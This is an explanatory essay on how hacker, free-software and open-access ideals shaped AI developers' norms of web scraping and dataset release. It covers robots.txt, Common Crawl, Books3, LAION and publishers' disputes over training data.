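# How ideals of internet openness shaped AI developers' norms on data collection and model release

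## What did the openness ideals say, and where did they come from?

The openness ideals are beliefs that information, code and knowledge should be free to read, copy, study and reuse. They developed among computer programmers in the United States from the late 1950s onward, spread with the internet, and had reached scientific publishing by the 2000s. They are relevant to how AI developers copy the web to train their models, publish their research, and release finished models for download. Observers disagree about how much the ideals explain these practices, since academic custom and commercial interest often lead developers to do the same things.

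Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by running a training program over a very large body of text. Much of this training data comes from web scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts the text well. Running the model takes only the weights and a modest amount of extra code, so anyone who has the weights file effectively has the model. A model is closed if the developer keeps that file on its own or a partner's servers and outsiders can only send queries. It is open-weight if anyone can download the weights, whatever the developer discloses about its data and code. "Open source" is a stronger claim. In software, it means that people may use, study, change and share a program and have the source code they need to do so. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains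 the software definition, published a separate one for AI only in 2024.

A norm here means a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, which they uphold through approval and criticism. Different groups adopted the openness ideals as norms at different times, and the ideals do not all require the same conduct.

### The hacker ethic

The journalist Steven Levy gave the oldest strand its name in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). In the late 1950s a dozen or so young programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), several of them from the model railroad club, spent their nights on the TX-0, a three-million-dollar computer that they could book in the small hours. "Hacker" meant an inventive programmer, and had nothing yet to do with breaking into other people's machines. Levy boiled their values down to six tenets:

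1. Access to computers, and to anything else one can learn from, should have no limits.
2. All information should be free.
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
4. Judge hackers by their hacking, and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
5. A computer is a fit instrument for making art, and a program can itself be beautiful.
6. Computers can improve people's lives.

The second tenet had a practical basis. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the students wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console, where anyone could use or improve them. Nobody had to write the same program twice, and the best version spread. Levy also reports a looser argument by analogy. A computer works only if bits flow freely between its parts, and hackers thought any other system would benefit from the same free flow.

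The practical argument is strong for a drawer of tools, because the people who filled the drawer had written the programs themselves and meant others to have them. It is weaker for information in general, where this is not always true. Some hackers did not make that distinction. They resented any barrier or law that kept them from taking things apart, and when the railroad club ran short of relays, a few members waited until dark and took some from where MIT stored them. Levy calls this "a willful blindness" in people who were otherwise scrupulously honest.

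It is unclear how far the ethic existed before Levy wrote it down. By his account, the TX-0 programmers issued no manifestos and hardly discussed their principles, so the six tenets are a reporter's reconstruction made some 25 years later. Many of the people he described recognised themselves in it, though. Levy recalled in *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”* (2014) that they gave him a year's worth of corrections within hours of getting the book, and congratulated him on capturing the essence of who they were. In *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls* (2012), the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman treats the phrase "hacker ethic" more loosely, as "shorthand for a mix of aesthetic and pragmatic imperatives", which seems about right for habits that nobody had codified.

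### Stewart Brand's remark

The best-known slogan of the openness ideals, "information wants to be free", is half of a sentence spoken in November 1984 by Stewart Brand, publisher of the countercultural *Whole Earth Catalog*. Brand had helped to bring three generations of hackers together in a former army camp near San Francisco, where Levy moderated a session on the hacker ethic. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, complained that companies sometimes decline to sell a program and also stop anyone else from having it. Brand then said, "On the one hand information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", but on the other, "information wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out" keeps falling. He added that the two conflict. Wozniak replied, "Information should be free but your time should not", a line that fewer people remember.

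Brand gives this wording in *The history of “information wants to be free”*, following a transcript that the *Whole Earth Review* printed in May 1985. A video of the session differs slightly. In it, according to the economics blog Digitopoly (2015), Brand said that information "almost" wants to be free and "sort of" wants to be expensive.

Levy's tenet holds that information *should* be free. Brand, who told Levy that he had been riffing on that tenet, changed "should" to "wants", which turned a moral rule into an observation that copying gets cheaper and prices come under pressure. In a 1987 book he repeated that information wants to be free and also wants to be expensive. He predicted that this tension would produce endless quarrels over copyright and "the moral rightness of casual distribution", and that each new device would make it worse. Brand was not saying that anyone may copy, but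 by 2009 people were using the shortened slogan that way. In *Information wants to be free … and expensive*, Siklos (2009) reported that hardly a day passed in media and technology circles without somebody invoking it to justify distributing or copying another person's work.

### Free software and Freedom 0

Richard Stallman turned the hackers' habit of sharing into a moral doctrine. He recalls in *The GNU Project* that when he joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1971, he became part of a community that had shared its software for many years. In the early 1980s, companies increasingly sold programs under licences that forbade sharing. Stallman resigned from MIT so that it would have no legal claim on his work, and set out to write a complete operating system, called GNU, that everyone could copy.

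In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) based his case for sharing software on the Golden Rule, which he took to mean that if he liked a program, he must share it with other people who liked it. He argued that a seller who makes each buyer promise not to share divides users, and that a programmer who signs such a promise betrays them. To the objection that authors have a right to control their work, he replied that copyright is a bargain that society makes for its own benefit and may reassess in each case. He thought society did not benefit from copyright on programs, for three reasons taken together. The easiest way to copy a program is from one neighbour to another; a program has source code, which people can read and change, distinct from the object code that the machine runs; and people use a program rather than read and enjoy it.

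In the GNU Manifesto, Richard Stallman contrasted programs with the printed books of an earlier age, for which he said that copyright "did little harm". Read literally, the manifesto doesn't justify copying novels or newspapers. The GNU Project later widened the argument, but not to all works. Its definition, *What is Free Software?*, extends the same arguments to "works that embody useful knowledge", such as textbooks and encyclopedias, and adds that any kind of work *can* be free.

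The same document sets out what free software is. The word refers to liberty and has nothing to do with price, and a program qualifies only if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, for which they need the source code.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on their modified versions.

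The numbering starts at zero because the GNU Project had three freedoms around 1990, and when it realised that it had left out the most basic one, it put that first rather than renumber the rest. Freedom 0 is the most demanding of the four. It lets any person or organisation use the program for any kind of job without telling the developer. In the project's words, "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose". A program whose licence forbids military use is therefore not free software, however good the author's motive. The project applies the same principle to government restrictions. A free licence may mention export controls, but it must not make obeying them a condition of use unless they are trivial. The permission must also be irrevocable for users who keep to its terms, so a developer cannot recall a program from everyone after some people have used it to do harm.

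### Copyleft, or how the strands conflict

A programmer can share a program by putting it in the public domain. But as the GNU Project explains in *What is Copyleft?*, a company can then improve the program and sell the result under the usual restrictions, so its customers don't get the freedom the programmer intended.

Copyleft uses copyright to keep shared software open. A developer claims copyright in a program, then adds terms that let anyone use, change and redistribute it as long as they pass on the same rights. The GNU General Public License is the main example. A company that ships a modified version as a closed product breaks the terms and so infringes the copyright. The GNU Project says that giving up the copyright would make copyleft impossible.

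This puts free software at odds with the hacker ethic it grew from. A hacker in Levy's sense sees copyright as one more rule that keeps curious people from information. Stallman thinks software vendors use copyright to oppress users, but he uses it himself to guarantee their freedom. Both sides of a dispute over copyleft can therefore appeal to openness in good faith. If someone copies a copylefted program and ignores its terms, they have done nothing wrong according to the tenet that all information should be free, but according to the rules of copyleft they have taken from the commons without giving back.

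### The turn to "open source"

In January 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. Eric Raymond, a programmer whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* had helped persuade the company, saw a chance to win over other businesses. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) describes how he and a few others met in Silicon Valley on 3 February and decided they needed a marketing campaign and a new name. The existing term, "free software", suggested that the software cost nothing. Worse, in his view, managers associated it with communism and hostility to intellectual property. The campaign would promote the new name, "open source", with "pragmatic tales, sweet to managers' and investors' ears", about reliability and cost.

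Christine Peterson, who came up with the term, remembers a milder motive. In a passage quoted in *The origin of the term 'open source'*, she writes that the problem with "free software" was that its apparent reference to price distracted newcomers, not that it had political connotations. In both accounts, the founders wanted businesses to listen. Later that month Raymond and the programmer Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative to look after the label. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), its definition of "open source" came from guidelines that the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, had approved for their own use.

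The terms "free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs, but their supporters have different reasons for favoring them. Stallman, in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical proprietary program that works better than any open rival. A pure open-source enthusiast would be surprised and ask for a copy, while a free-software activist would turn it down and start writing a replacement. The case for open source is a claim about results, including the many-eyes argument that code becomes safer when more people can inspect it, so evidence can count against it. Bad results do not refute the case for free software, because it is a claim about rights. Someone who says that AI should be "open" may be making either claim.

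The belief that software should be free persisted after the new label appeared. Stallman cites a survey by Lakhani and Wolf in which a considerable fraction of developers gave this belief as a motive for their work. Lakhani and Wolf recruited the developers through SourceForge, a site that did not promote the belief.

### Open access and Swartz's manifesto

Researchers write scientific papers without payment from the journals, often with public funding, and commercial publishers then charge libraries for access. The open-access movement responded by asking scientists to keep their copyrights and put new papers online for anyone to read, so sharing depended on their consent.

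Aaron Swartz, a young programmer and activist, thought this too slow, since it did nothing for the papers that publishers already owned. In the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, Swartz (2008) told students, librarians and scientists with library passwords that they had a duty to share what they could access. He called sharing "a moral imperative" and placed openly breaking unjust laws in the tradition of civil disobedience. His proposals ranged from lawful to plainly unlawful. He wanted people to collect works that were out of copyright, buy secret databases and publish them, and download scientific journals and upload them to file-sharing networks. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged Swartz over the bulk downloading of journal articles through MIT's network. He died by suicide in January 2013 while the case was pending.

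Swartz's manifesto comes closer than any other text in this tradition to justifying copying without permission. "We need to take information, wherever it is stored", he wrote, but he wanted the copies shared with the world. He also called it outrageous to scan entire libraries and let only Google read them. His argument therefore would not cover a company that copied every journal and kept the result to itself.

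### "Code is speech"

In the early 1990s the United States government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, and putting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Phil Zimmermann, who released the encryption program PGP in 1991, spent about three years under criminal investigation before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. His supporters showed how odd the rule was when MIT Press published the source code as a printed book, which anyone could lawfully take abroad and scan.

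Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, took the argument to court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, and claimed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On this view, programmers write source code for one another to read, so a government that requires a licence before publication is censoring them. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the appeals court upheld her decision in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

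Legal protection for code as speech has limits. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post it, because the program also performs a function when someone runs it.

"Code is speech" is a narrower idea than the other openness ideals. It limits what the state may do but doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so a company can keep all its code secret without violating it. Because of this idea, programmers came to regard government limits on releasing software as a form of censorship.

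### What the scholars found

In the early 1960s many Americans saw computers as bleak tools of the cold war, but people later came to expect freedom from them. Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, used archives and publications to trace this change. His book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows the circle around Stewart Brand, which connected San Francisco bohemians with the engineers to the south from the late 1960s to the late 1990s, first through the *Whole Earth Catalog* and later online. In an interview, *Don't Be Evil* (2017), Turner distinguishes two countercultures that are often confused: the New Left, which used politics to change politics, and the "New Communalists", who moved to communes and hoped to change consciousness with small-scale tools. By 1973 nearly all the communes had failed and many of their members needed work. Brand's friends began to present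 the computer as the tool that would succeed where the communes had failed.

Brand's version of this history ran in *Time* in 1995 under the headline "We Owe It All to the Hippies". Turner treats that story as a popular legend, and his book gives much of the credit to the military-funded laboratories of the 1940s and 1950s, whose staff already worked in loose, collaborative teams. In the interview he also describes an argument he encountered inside Google around 2007, that because information is good for people and Google provides information, what is good for Google is good for people. Turner thought the wish to do good was sincere, but saw that it had become mixed with the wish to prosper.

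In *The Californian Ideology*, the London media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron (1995) criticized a faith that joins "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". Its followers expected the internet to become both an electronic agora, where everyone speaks freely, and an electronic marketplace. They saw no need to choose between the two because they believed technology would deliver both by itself. Barbrook and Cameron disputed the free-market half of this faith by pointing out that American taxpayers had funded the internet for its first twenty years, and that hobbyists who gave their work away had laid the groundwork for Apple and Microsoft.

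Their essay is a polemic with no fieldwork behind it, and it drew immediate criticism. Louis Rossetto, the founder of *Wired*, accused them of "a profound ignorance of how technology actually diffuses through society", and a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture objected that technological utopianism had hardly defined that movement. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, agree that parts of the essay exaggerate but think it unwise to dismiss it as a caricature, since Turner's history and later ethnographies of Silicon Valley support much of its account.

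The anthropologist Christopher Kelty spent time among self-described geeks and then turned to archives. He calls the group they formed a "recursive public", meaning people who care about, and can build and repair, the technical and legal means that allow them to be a group. They argue about the internet over the internet, using software and licences that they wrote. A clause in a licence can rouse passion because its users see it as part of their constitution. *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008) illustrates the idea with Netscape's release of its source code. The company's engineers had long argued that sharing the code would improve it, but management acted only after Frank Hecker, a sales manager, wrote a business case. Netscape then drafted a licence that reserved special rights to itself, and free-software programmers protested. The release brought no windfall, but it eventually led to the Firefox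 browser.

Coleman did her fieldwork from 2001 to 2003, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and among Debian developers, and published it as *Coding Freedom* in 2013. She found that few developers arrived with a philosophy. They learned the ethics by taking part. Debian, for example, questioned applicants on its social contract and licensing guidelines before admitting them. She also traced how developers adopted the idea that "code is speech" after the arrests and lawsuits over DVD-unlocking and similar programs, when some of them rewrote the forbidden code as poetry. Most avoided politics beyond software. Her work is the best evidence that the openness ideals worked as norms that a community taught and enforced, but it comes from volunteers who, unlike employees of an AI company, had chosen to join a project founded on those ideals.

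### The older norm of science

Well before the TX-0, scientists had their own rule about sharing. The American sociologist Robert Merton described it in a 1942 essay as one of four norms of science. He called it "communism", meaning common ownership, though later writers often prefer "communalism". Merton argued that findings belong to the community because they build on earlier findings. Under this norm, a discoverer has no right to withhold a result or charge for its use, but may claim recognition for it, which is why scientists share freely yet fight bitterly over who was first.

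Merton's norm is a rival explanation for much of what AI researchers do. Someone who posts a paper and its code online on the day it is finished might be following Stallman, or might be following a custom that chemists and physicists had long before software existed. But Merton's norm covers only a scientist's own results, which are shared in exchange for credit. It gives no permission to copy the work of novelists, photographers and journalists, and it does not require that strangers be able to run the apparatus for any purpose, as Freedom 0 does for software. Academic custom therefore explains less of what AI developers do beyond publishing their findings.

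Stallman's memories of the AI Lab fit either account. He wrote that for more than ten years, some of the world's best programmers worked there for far less money than they could have earned elsewhere, and that part of their reward was "fame and appreciation", the kind Merton had in mind. Most of them later left when they were offered a lot of money to do the same interesting work.

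## How did copying the open web become the normal way to get training data?

AI developers came to copy millions of strangers' web pages by following several defaults that web engineers, judges and other researchers had already set, mostly for purposes unrelated to training models.

### A file that lets crawlers in by default

A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, then follows the links on it to download more pages. When the first crawlers appeared, around 1993, people used them to compile directories of new sites or to check that their own site worked. Many people ran a website from a home computer, and a few overzealous crawlers could break the site and run up the owner's phone bill (Pierce, 2024, *The text file that runs the internet*). Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed that site owners put a plain-text file at a fixed address on their server, listing the pages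 that some or all crawlers should leave alone. He first called the file RobotsNotWanted.txt and later robots.txt. In July 1994, he told a forum of web developers that most crawlers in operation already used it or would soon (Koster, 1994, *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*).

Koster's rules let crawlers visit a site unless its owner objects. When the robots.txt file is missing or empty, "all robots will consider themselves welcome", according to The Web Robots Pages. If crawlers had needed permission, early search tools would have had very little to index, since most site owners had never heard of the file. Pierce also sees in this default a somewhat optimistic belief that most robots were good and had good makers.

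Koster and his collaborators created robots.txt to solve traffic problems caused by crawlers that sent rapid-fire requests, repeatedly downloaded the same files, or strayed into endless or temporary pages. They did not address what a crawler's operator might later do with the copies, so the file lets a site owner specify which crawlers may fetch a page but not how the copies may be used. As they acknowledged, only a server's administrator can edit the file, so a novelist whose story is on a magazine's website has no say in what it allows.

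Nobody enforces robots.txt. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which Koster wrote with Illyes and two other Google employees. It keeps the old default that a crawler may fetch a page if no rule matches. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* says the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and that owners who want real control should use something like a password. This was meant as a security warning, but both sides can use it in an argument about training data. A developer can say that a page without a password is open to all, while a publisher can answer that the lack of a rule in robots.txt never authorised anything.

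### Search engines and the Google Books ruling

Search engines gave site owners a reason to keep the default. Google copied their pages and sent them readers in return. Tony Stubblebine, who runs the publishing platform Medium, told Pierce that the trade was "win-win". The decision was easy for most sites, and owners got used to a commercial company copying everything they published, on terms nobody had written down.

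American courts then approved much of the practice. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer in Nevada sued Google for storing copies of his web pages and showing them to searchers. Field knew he could have prevented this by adding a short tag to each page, but he had left it out. The federal court held that he had therefore given Google an implied licence. This was only one trial court's decision, and Field had set out to provoke a lawsuit, but the ruling gave some legal weight to the engineers' convention of treating people who could opt out and didn't as having agreed.

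The Google Books case involved books that their authors had not put online. Starting in 2004, Google borrowed books from university libraries and scanned them. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), it copied tens of millions of books without the rights holders' permission. The U.S. Copyright Office adds in its summary that Google gave the libraries digital copies, kept its own, and built an index that showed searchers short "snippets" of text. The Authors Guild and several writers sued. In October 2015 a federal appeals court held that the scanning, the search function and the snippets were all fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without consent.

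Judge Pierre Leval reasoned that Google had copied the books for a new purpose, telling people about them, and that the snippets were too short and scattered to replace a book. Google had to copy each book whole because a search index needs every word. Here too, rights holders could opt out by asking Google to remove a book from snippet view.

AI developers could conclude from this ruling that a company may copy millions of whole works for profit if what it shows the public does not replace them. In 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI and intellectual property, and OpenAI cited the case in its reply to argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use. The comparison with Google is strong for the copying but weaker for the product, because Google's search results pointed people to books, whereas a chatbot's answer may leave them no reason to visit the source.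 Authors and publishers have since gone to court over whether AI products replace their works.

### Common Crawl

Aaron Swartz had complained in 2008 that only Google would be able to read the libraries it scanned. Gil Elbaz had a similar worry about the web. Google bought his company in 2003, and its software became Google's advertising system, AdSense. Elbaz worked at Google until 2007. He later said in an interview that Google's store of data was "an incredible advantage" and that he feared it would become a "monopoly of innovation". He founded a business, Factual, to sell location data to other companies, and a nonprofit, Common Crawl, to copy the web and give the copies away. His family's foundation paid for nearly all of Common Crawl's work for more than fifteen years. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008, and its archive now exceeds ten petabytes, or ten million gigabytes. About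 once a month it adds a crawl, typically of more than two billion pages, which anyone can download for free from Amazon's servers.

The fullest account of Common Crawl is *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), by Stefan Baack, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation. Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each. He also went through 376 threads on its public mailing list from January 2020 to October 2023, searched the list by keyword back to 2011, and read the website, the engineer's slides, three published interviews with Elbaz and remarks by two former directors. The study is good evidence of how the people in charge understand their work, but weaker evidence of why AI developers chose the data, because Baack did not interview any of them.

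The director told Baack that anyone could in principle collect the pages themselves, but that a researcher who needs a billion of them before starting faces a lot of work. Common Crawl does that work once for everybody. This ideal is narrower than "all information should be free" because it serves people who write programs. Copyright law also pushed the project toward an archive suited to programs. To stay within fair use, Common Crawl takes only a sample of pages from each site, mostly leaves out images, and stores the text in large files that are awkward for reading a single article.

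Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen its pages almost entirely by a formula called harmonic centrality, which scores each web domain by how easily one can reach it through links from other domains. If d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain y to domain x, the score of x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other domain y.

If 100 domains link directly to a newspaper and another 1,000 lead to it in two steps, they add 100 × 1 + 1,000 × ½ = 600 to its score. The crawler is more likely to visit domains with high scores and takes more pages from them, so it favours sites that are already well connected. Around half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in earlier ones. English dominates, partly because the crawler works from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. The engineer told Baack that the archive holds a "very,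 very small" part of the web, though developers and journalists often call it a copy of the internet.

Common Crawl removes spam but does not otherwise filter pages by content. Its director said that someone measuring hate speech in a country needs the hate speech to be in the data. That is a good reason for an archive that social scientists use, but the policy leaves each developer who trains a chatbot on the data to find and remove whatever would make the chatbot dangerous or abusive. Baack criticizes Common Crawl for wanting to include such material without taking responsibility for labelling it.

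The director extended the same hacker tenet to machines. He told Baack that letting people but not machines read a web page is "a disparity that we would challenge", and that anyone who dislikes what a language model does should deal with it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, likewise called automated access to public information a central value of a free and open internet. She pointed out that journalists use crawlers to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old websites, and shoppers rely on them to compare prices.

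These examples show that a general ban on machine reading would do harm, but they leave open whether training is the same kind of reading. A person who reads an article does not usually keep a full copy and give it to every company that asks, and cannot, by reading, produce a service that answers millions of other people's questions. Defenders of crawling reply that search engines also store full copies and serve millions, so the argument returns to whether the product sends readers to the source.

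Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, and by the time of Baack's interviews a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, were using it to keep the crawler out. Their refusals may affect AI developers less than one would expect. Common Crawl cites a paper from the 2025 COLM conference on language modelling, which found that respecting such refusals made almost no difference to how much general knowledge a model acquired.

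### Filtered copies, and why researchers reused them

Developers filter the raw archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse. In 2019 Google researchers filtered a single monthly crawl to produce the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which they used to train a family of models called T5. They kept only English text, removed lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and dropped every page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. The list was meant mainly to catch pornography, but it also removed harmless pages from gay and transgender communities.

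Other developers trained a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to recognise good writing. The volunteer research group EleutherAI did this for Pile-CC, its filtered copy of part of Common Crawl, released in 2020. Its examples of good writing were pages that people had linked to on the forum site Reddit and that had received at least three upvotes. The classifier scored the Common Crawl pages by how closely they resembled those examples, so Reddit users' taste in effect decided which other pages went into the dataset. EleutherAI set the passing score to get a dataset of the size it wanted.

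The usual filters Baack lists check a page's language, its vocabulary, its resemblance to approved writing and whether it repeats another page. None checks whether the author would agree to its use. By the time a developer downloaded C4 or Pile-CC, the only refusals that had counted were robots.txt entries in place when the crawler visited.

Once a filtered copy existed, researchers had a scientific reason to keep using it, even if they had doubts about the source. When two models learn from different text, researchers can't tell whether the better one performs better because of its design or its text. Training both on the same text removes that uncertainty. Baack gives the example of BigScience, a year-long research workshop in 2021 and 2022 that set out to build a more open, multilingual model and assembled its own dataset. Its members still added a filtered version of Common Crawl, because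 leaving it out would be "too much of a departure" and might invalidate comparisons with earlier models.

That motive is academic custom rather than a belief in openness, and it helps explain why the practice lasted. But BigScience is only one project, and low cost must also have mattered a lot. According to Common Crawl, the longer version of Baack's study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered copies of Common Crawl's data. Google, Microsoft, Meta and later OpenAI could afford their own crawlers. Almost all other developers who disclosed their data, including the makers of the most transparent models, appeared to rely on Common Crawl.

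### GPT-3's data mix

OpenAI relied heavily on the archive to train GPT-3, published in 2020. Some writers say the archive supplied more than 80% of the training data and others say 60%, but both figures come from the same table in OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

| Source | Tokens collected (billions) | Share of the collection | Share of the text used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
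| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% |

The collection came to 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion and did not draw them in proportion to the size of each source. It took 60% of them from Common Crawl. That is 180 billion tokens out of the 410 billion available, so the model never saw more than half of that text. It took 3% from Wikipedia, or about 9 billion tokens from a source that held 3 billion, so the model read a typical Wikipedia article about three times. OpenAI did this on purpose, because it thought the smaller sources were better written. (The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

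Baack writes that more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset collected for GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, which is the relevant figure for how much OpenAI copied. The *New York Times*'s complaint against OpenAI gives a figure of 60%, repeated in Tobitt (2026), *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. This is Common Crawl's share of the text used to train the model, so it better reflects how much Common Crawl shaped the result. Even the 80% figure understates the copying, because OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and discarded nearly 99% of it.

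Of the two book collections, OpenAI disclosed only that they came from the internet.

### Books3

Independent developers who wanted to build something like GPT-3 could download Common Crawl but had no comparable supply of books. Long books help train a model to keep track of a subject over many pages. In 2020 a developer named Shawn Presser published a collection of nearly 200,000 books in plain text, most of them under copyright. He called it Books3, after OpenAI's Books1 and Books2. He had downloaded a copy of Bibliotik, a shadow library (a website that offers copyrighted books without permission). Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Presser converted the e-books with an updated version of a program Aaron Swartz had written more than a decade earlier.

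EleutherAI included Books3 in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte training dataset released at the end of 2020, alongside Pile-CC and 20 other parts. In its paper on the dataset, EleutherAI separated three questions that people often conflate: whether data is public, whether using it complies with the terms of the site it came from, and whether its authors consented. It argued that its use was fair because a training file serves a different purpose from the original work, and that it needed complete texts to get good results. This closely follows the reasoning in Google Books, but Google had scanned books that libraries lawfully owned and never offered the public the full text of books under copyright, whereas anyone could download Books3 whole.

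Presser told Reisner that it would be better if nobody needed something like Books3, but that without it only OpenAI could do what OpenAI was doing. Elbaz had made the same argument about Google. It is a real argument from openness, and Presser met Swartz's condition by sharing the copies with everyone. But it justifies taking books on the grounds that a competitor is presumed to have taken them already, and every later developer can repeat it. The authors, who were not OpenAI's allies and gained nothing from the competition, also barely figure in it.

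Books3 was meant to help small developers catch up with a rich one, but Presser also could not control who benefited from it. Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world, reported in 2023 that it had trained its first LLaMA models partly on the dataset.

### LAION's image dataset

Developers of image models followed a similar route. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, but did not release the 400 million captioned images it had used to train the model. A group of volunteers, including Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, decided to build an open equivalent of that dataset. They called themselves LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, and published 400 million image-caption pairs that year. In 2022 they released LAION-5B, which contained 5.85 billion pairs.

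LAION's members searched Common Crawl's files, rather than crawling the web themselves, for links to images with alt text, the short description web authors add for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded each image and used CLIP, which OpenAI had released, to score how well the text matched it. They discarded about nine-tenths of some 50 billion candidates. For the rest, LAION published the link, text and scores but not the image, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the images again. LAION described the result as an index to the internet. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of this dataset, LAION-5B.

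In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory audited the dataset and found links to images of child sexual abuse. He started with entries that LAION's software had marked as very probably unsafe. To avoid viewing the images, he sent their links to services that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched for other entries that closely resembled the matches. Thiel reported 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had gone dead and fingerprinting can detect only images that investigators have already recorded. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 published a revised version with 2,236 links removed.

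The suspected entries made up fewer than one in a million, but possessing even one such image is a crime in most countries. This is a hard case for the view that developers should deal with bad material at the point of use, because making the copy is itself the offence, whatever the model later does. Common Crawl collects few images and LAION distributed only links, so the people who downloaded the linked images for training ended up with the illegal files. They had some warning, since researchers had already found a significant amount of offensive content in LAION's first, smaller dataset, as Baack notes.

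Will Orr and Kate Crawford interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* (2024), and the interviews suggest why nobody caught this earlier. The creators repeatedly described four difficulties. They felt pressure to make datasets larger though they knew size had drawbacks, they were short of money and staff, they relied on shortcuts to find material and judge its quality, and they were unsure who was accountable for the result. In these accounts, openness matters more because it is convenient than because creators believe in it, since a free archive that others already use is the obvious shortcut for a small team without funds. However, interviewees may find it easier to admit to a lack of resources than to a lack of concern.

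### *The Atlantic*'s investigation of Common Crawl

In November 2025, Reisner reported in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* that Common Crawl's archive contained large numbers of paywalled articles. On many news sites, the server sends the whole article and a script in the reader's browser then hides it from anyone who has not paid. Common Crawl's crawler does not run the script, so it saves the full text. Reisner also reported that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles when the articles were still in the archive. These included articles from the *New York Times* and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance. The search tool on Common Crawl's website could show "no captures" for a site whose pages remained in the archive. Reisner wrote that the organisation appeared to be lying to publishers.

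Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying and said that the crawler doesn't log in to websites, go behind paywalls or evade restrictions. If the server sends the full article before the paywall hides it, Skrenta and Reisner can both be right about what happens and still disagree about whether it counts as getting past a paywall.

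Skrenta conceded that Common Crawl does not delete pages from its existing archive files when publishers ask for removal. He wrote that the files are in a format that cannot be edited "without breaking their integrity", so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. He called this standard practice in web archiving. It may be, but publishers who ask for removal want AI developers to stop getting their articles, and developers can still download the old files. Skrenta's claim in the same post that Common Crawl complies with removal requests is true only if "removal" means leaving pages out of future crawls and search results.

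Reisner had also suggested that Common Crawl was growing closer to the AI industry. Skrenta answered that AI companies' donations were a small fraction of its operating needs and gave donors no control. The News Media Alliance, a trade group for American news publishers, cites 2024 tax filings in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026). By its count, companies and foundations with close ties to generative AI or data brokers gave more than 60% of the donated money, and over half of those donations came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation. Both statements could be accurate, because Skrenta compares the donations with operating needs and the Alliance compares them with total donations. Neither statement shows that a donor influenced what Common Crawl collects.

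Skrenta told Reisner more bluntly that publishers should not have put their content on the internet "if you didn't want it to be on the internet". His remark goes much further than the 1994 default. Koster's rules let a crawler visit a page unless the owner objected, but left open what anyone could do with the copy, or for how long.

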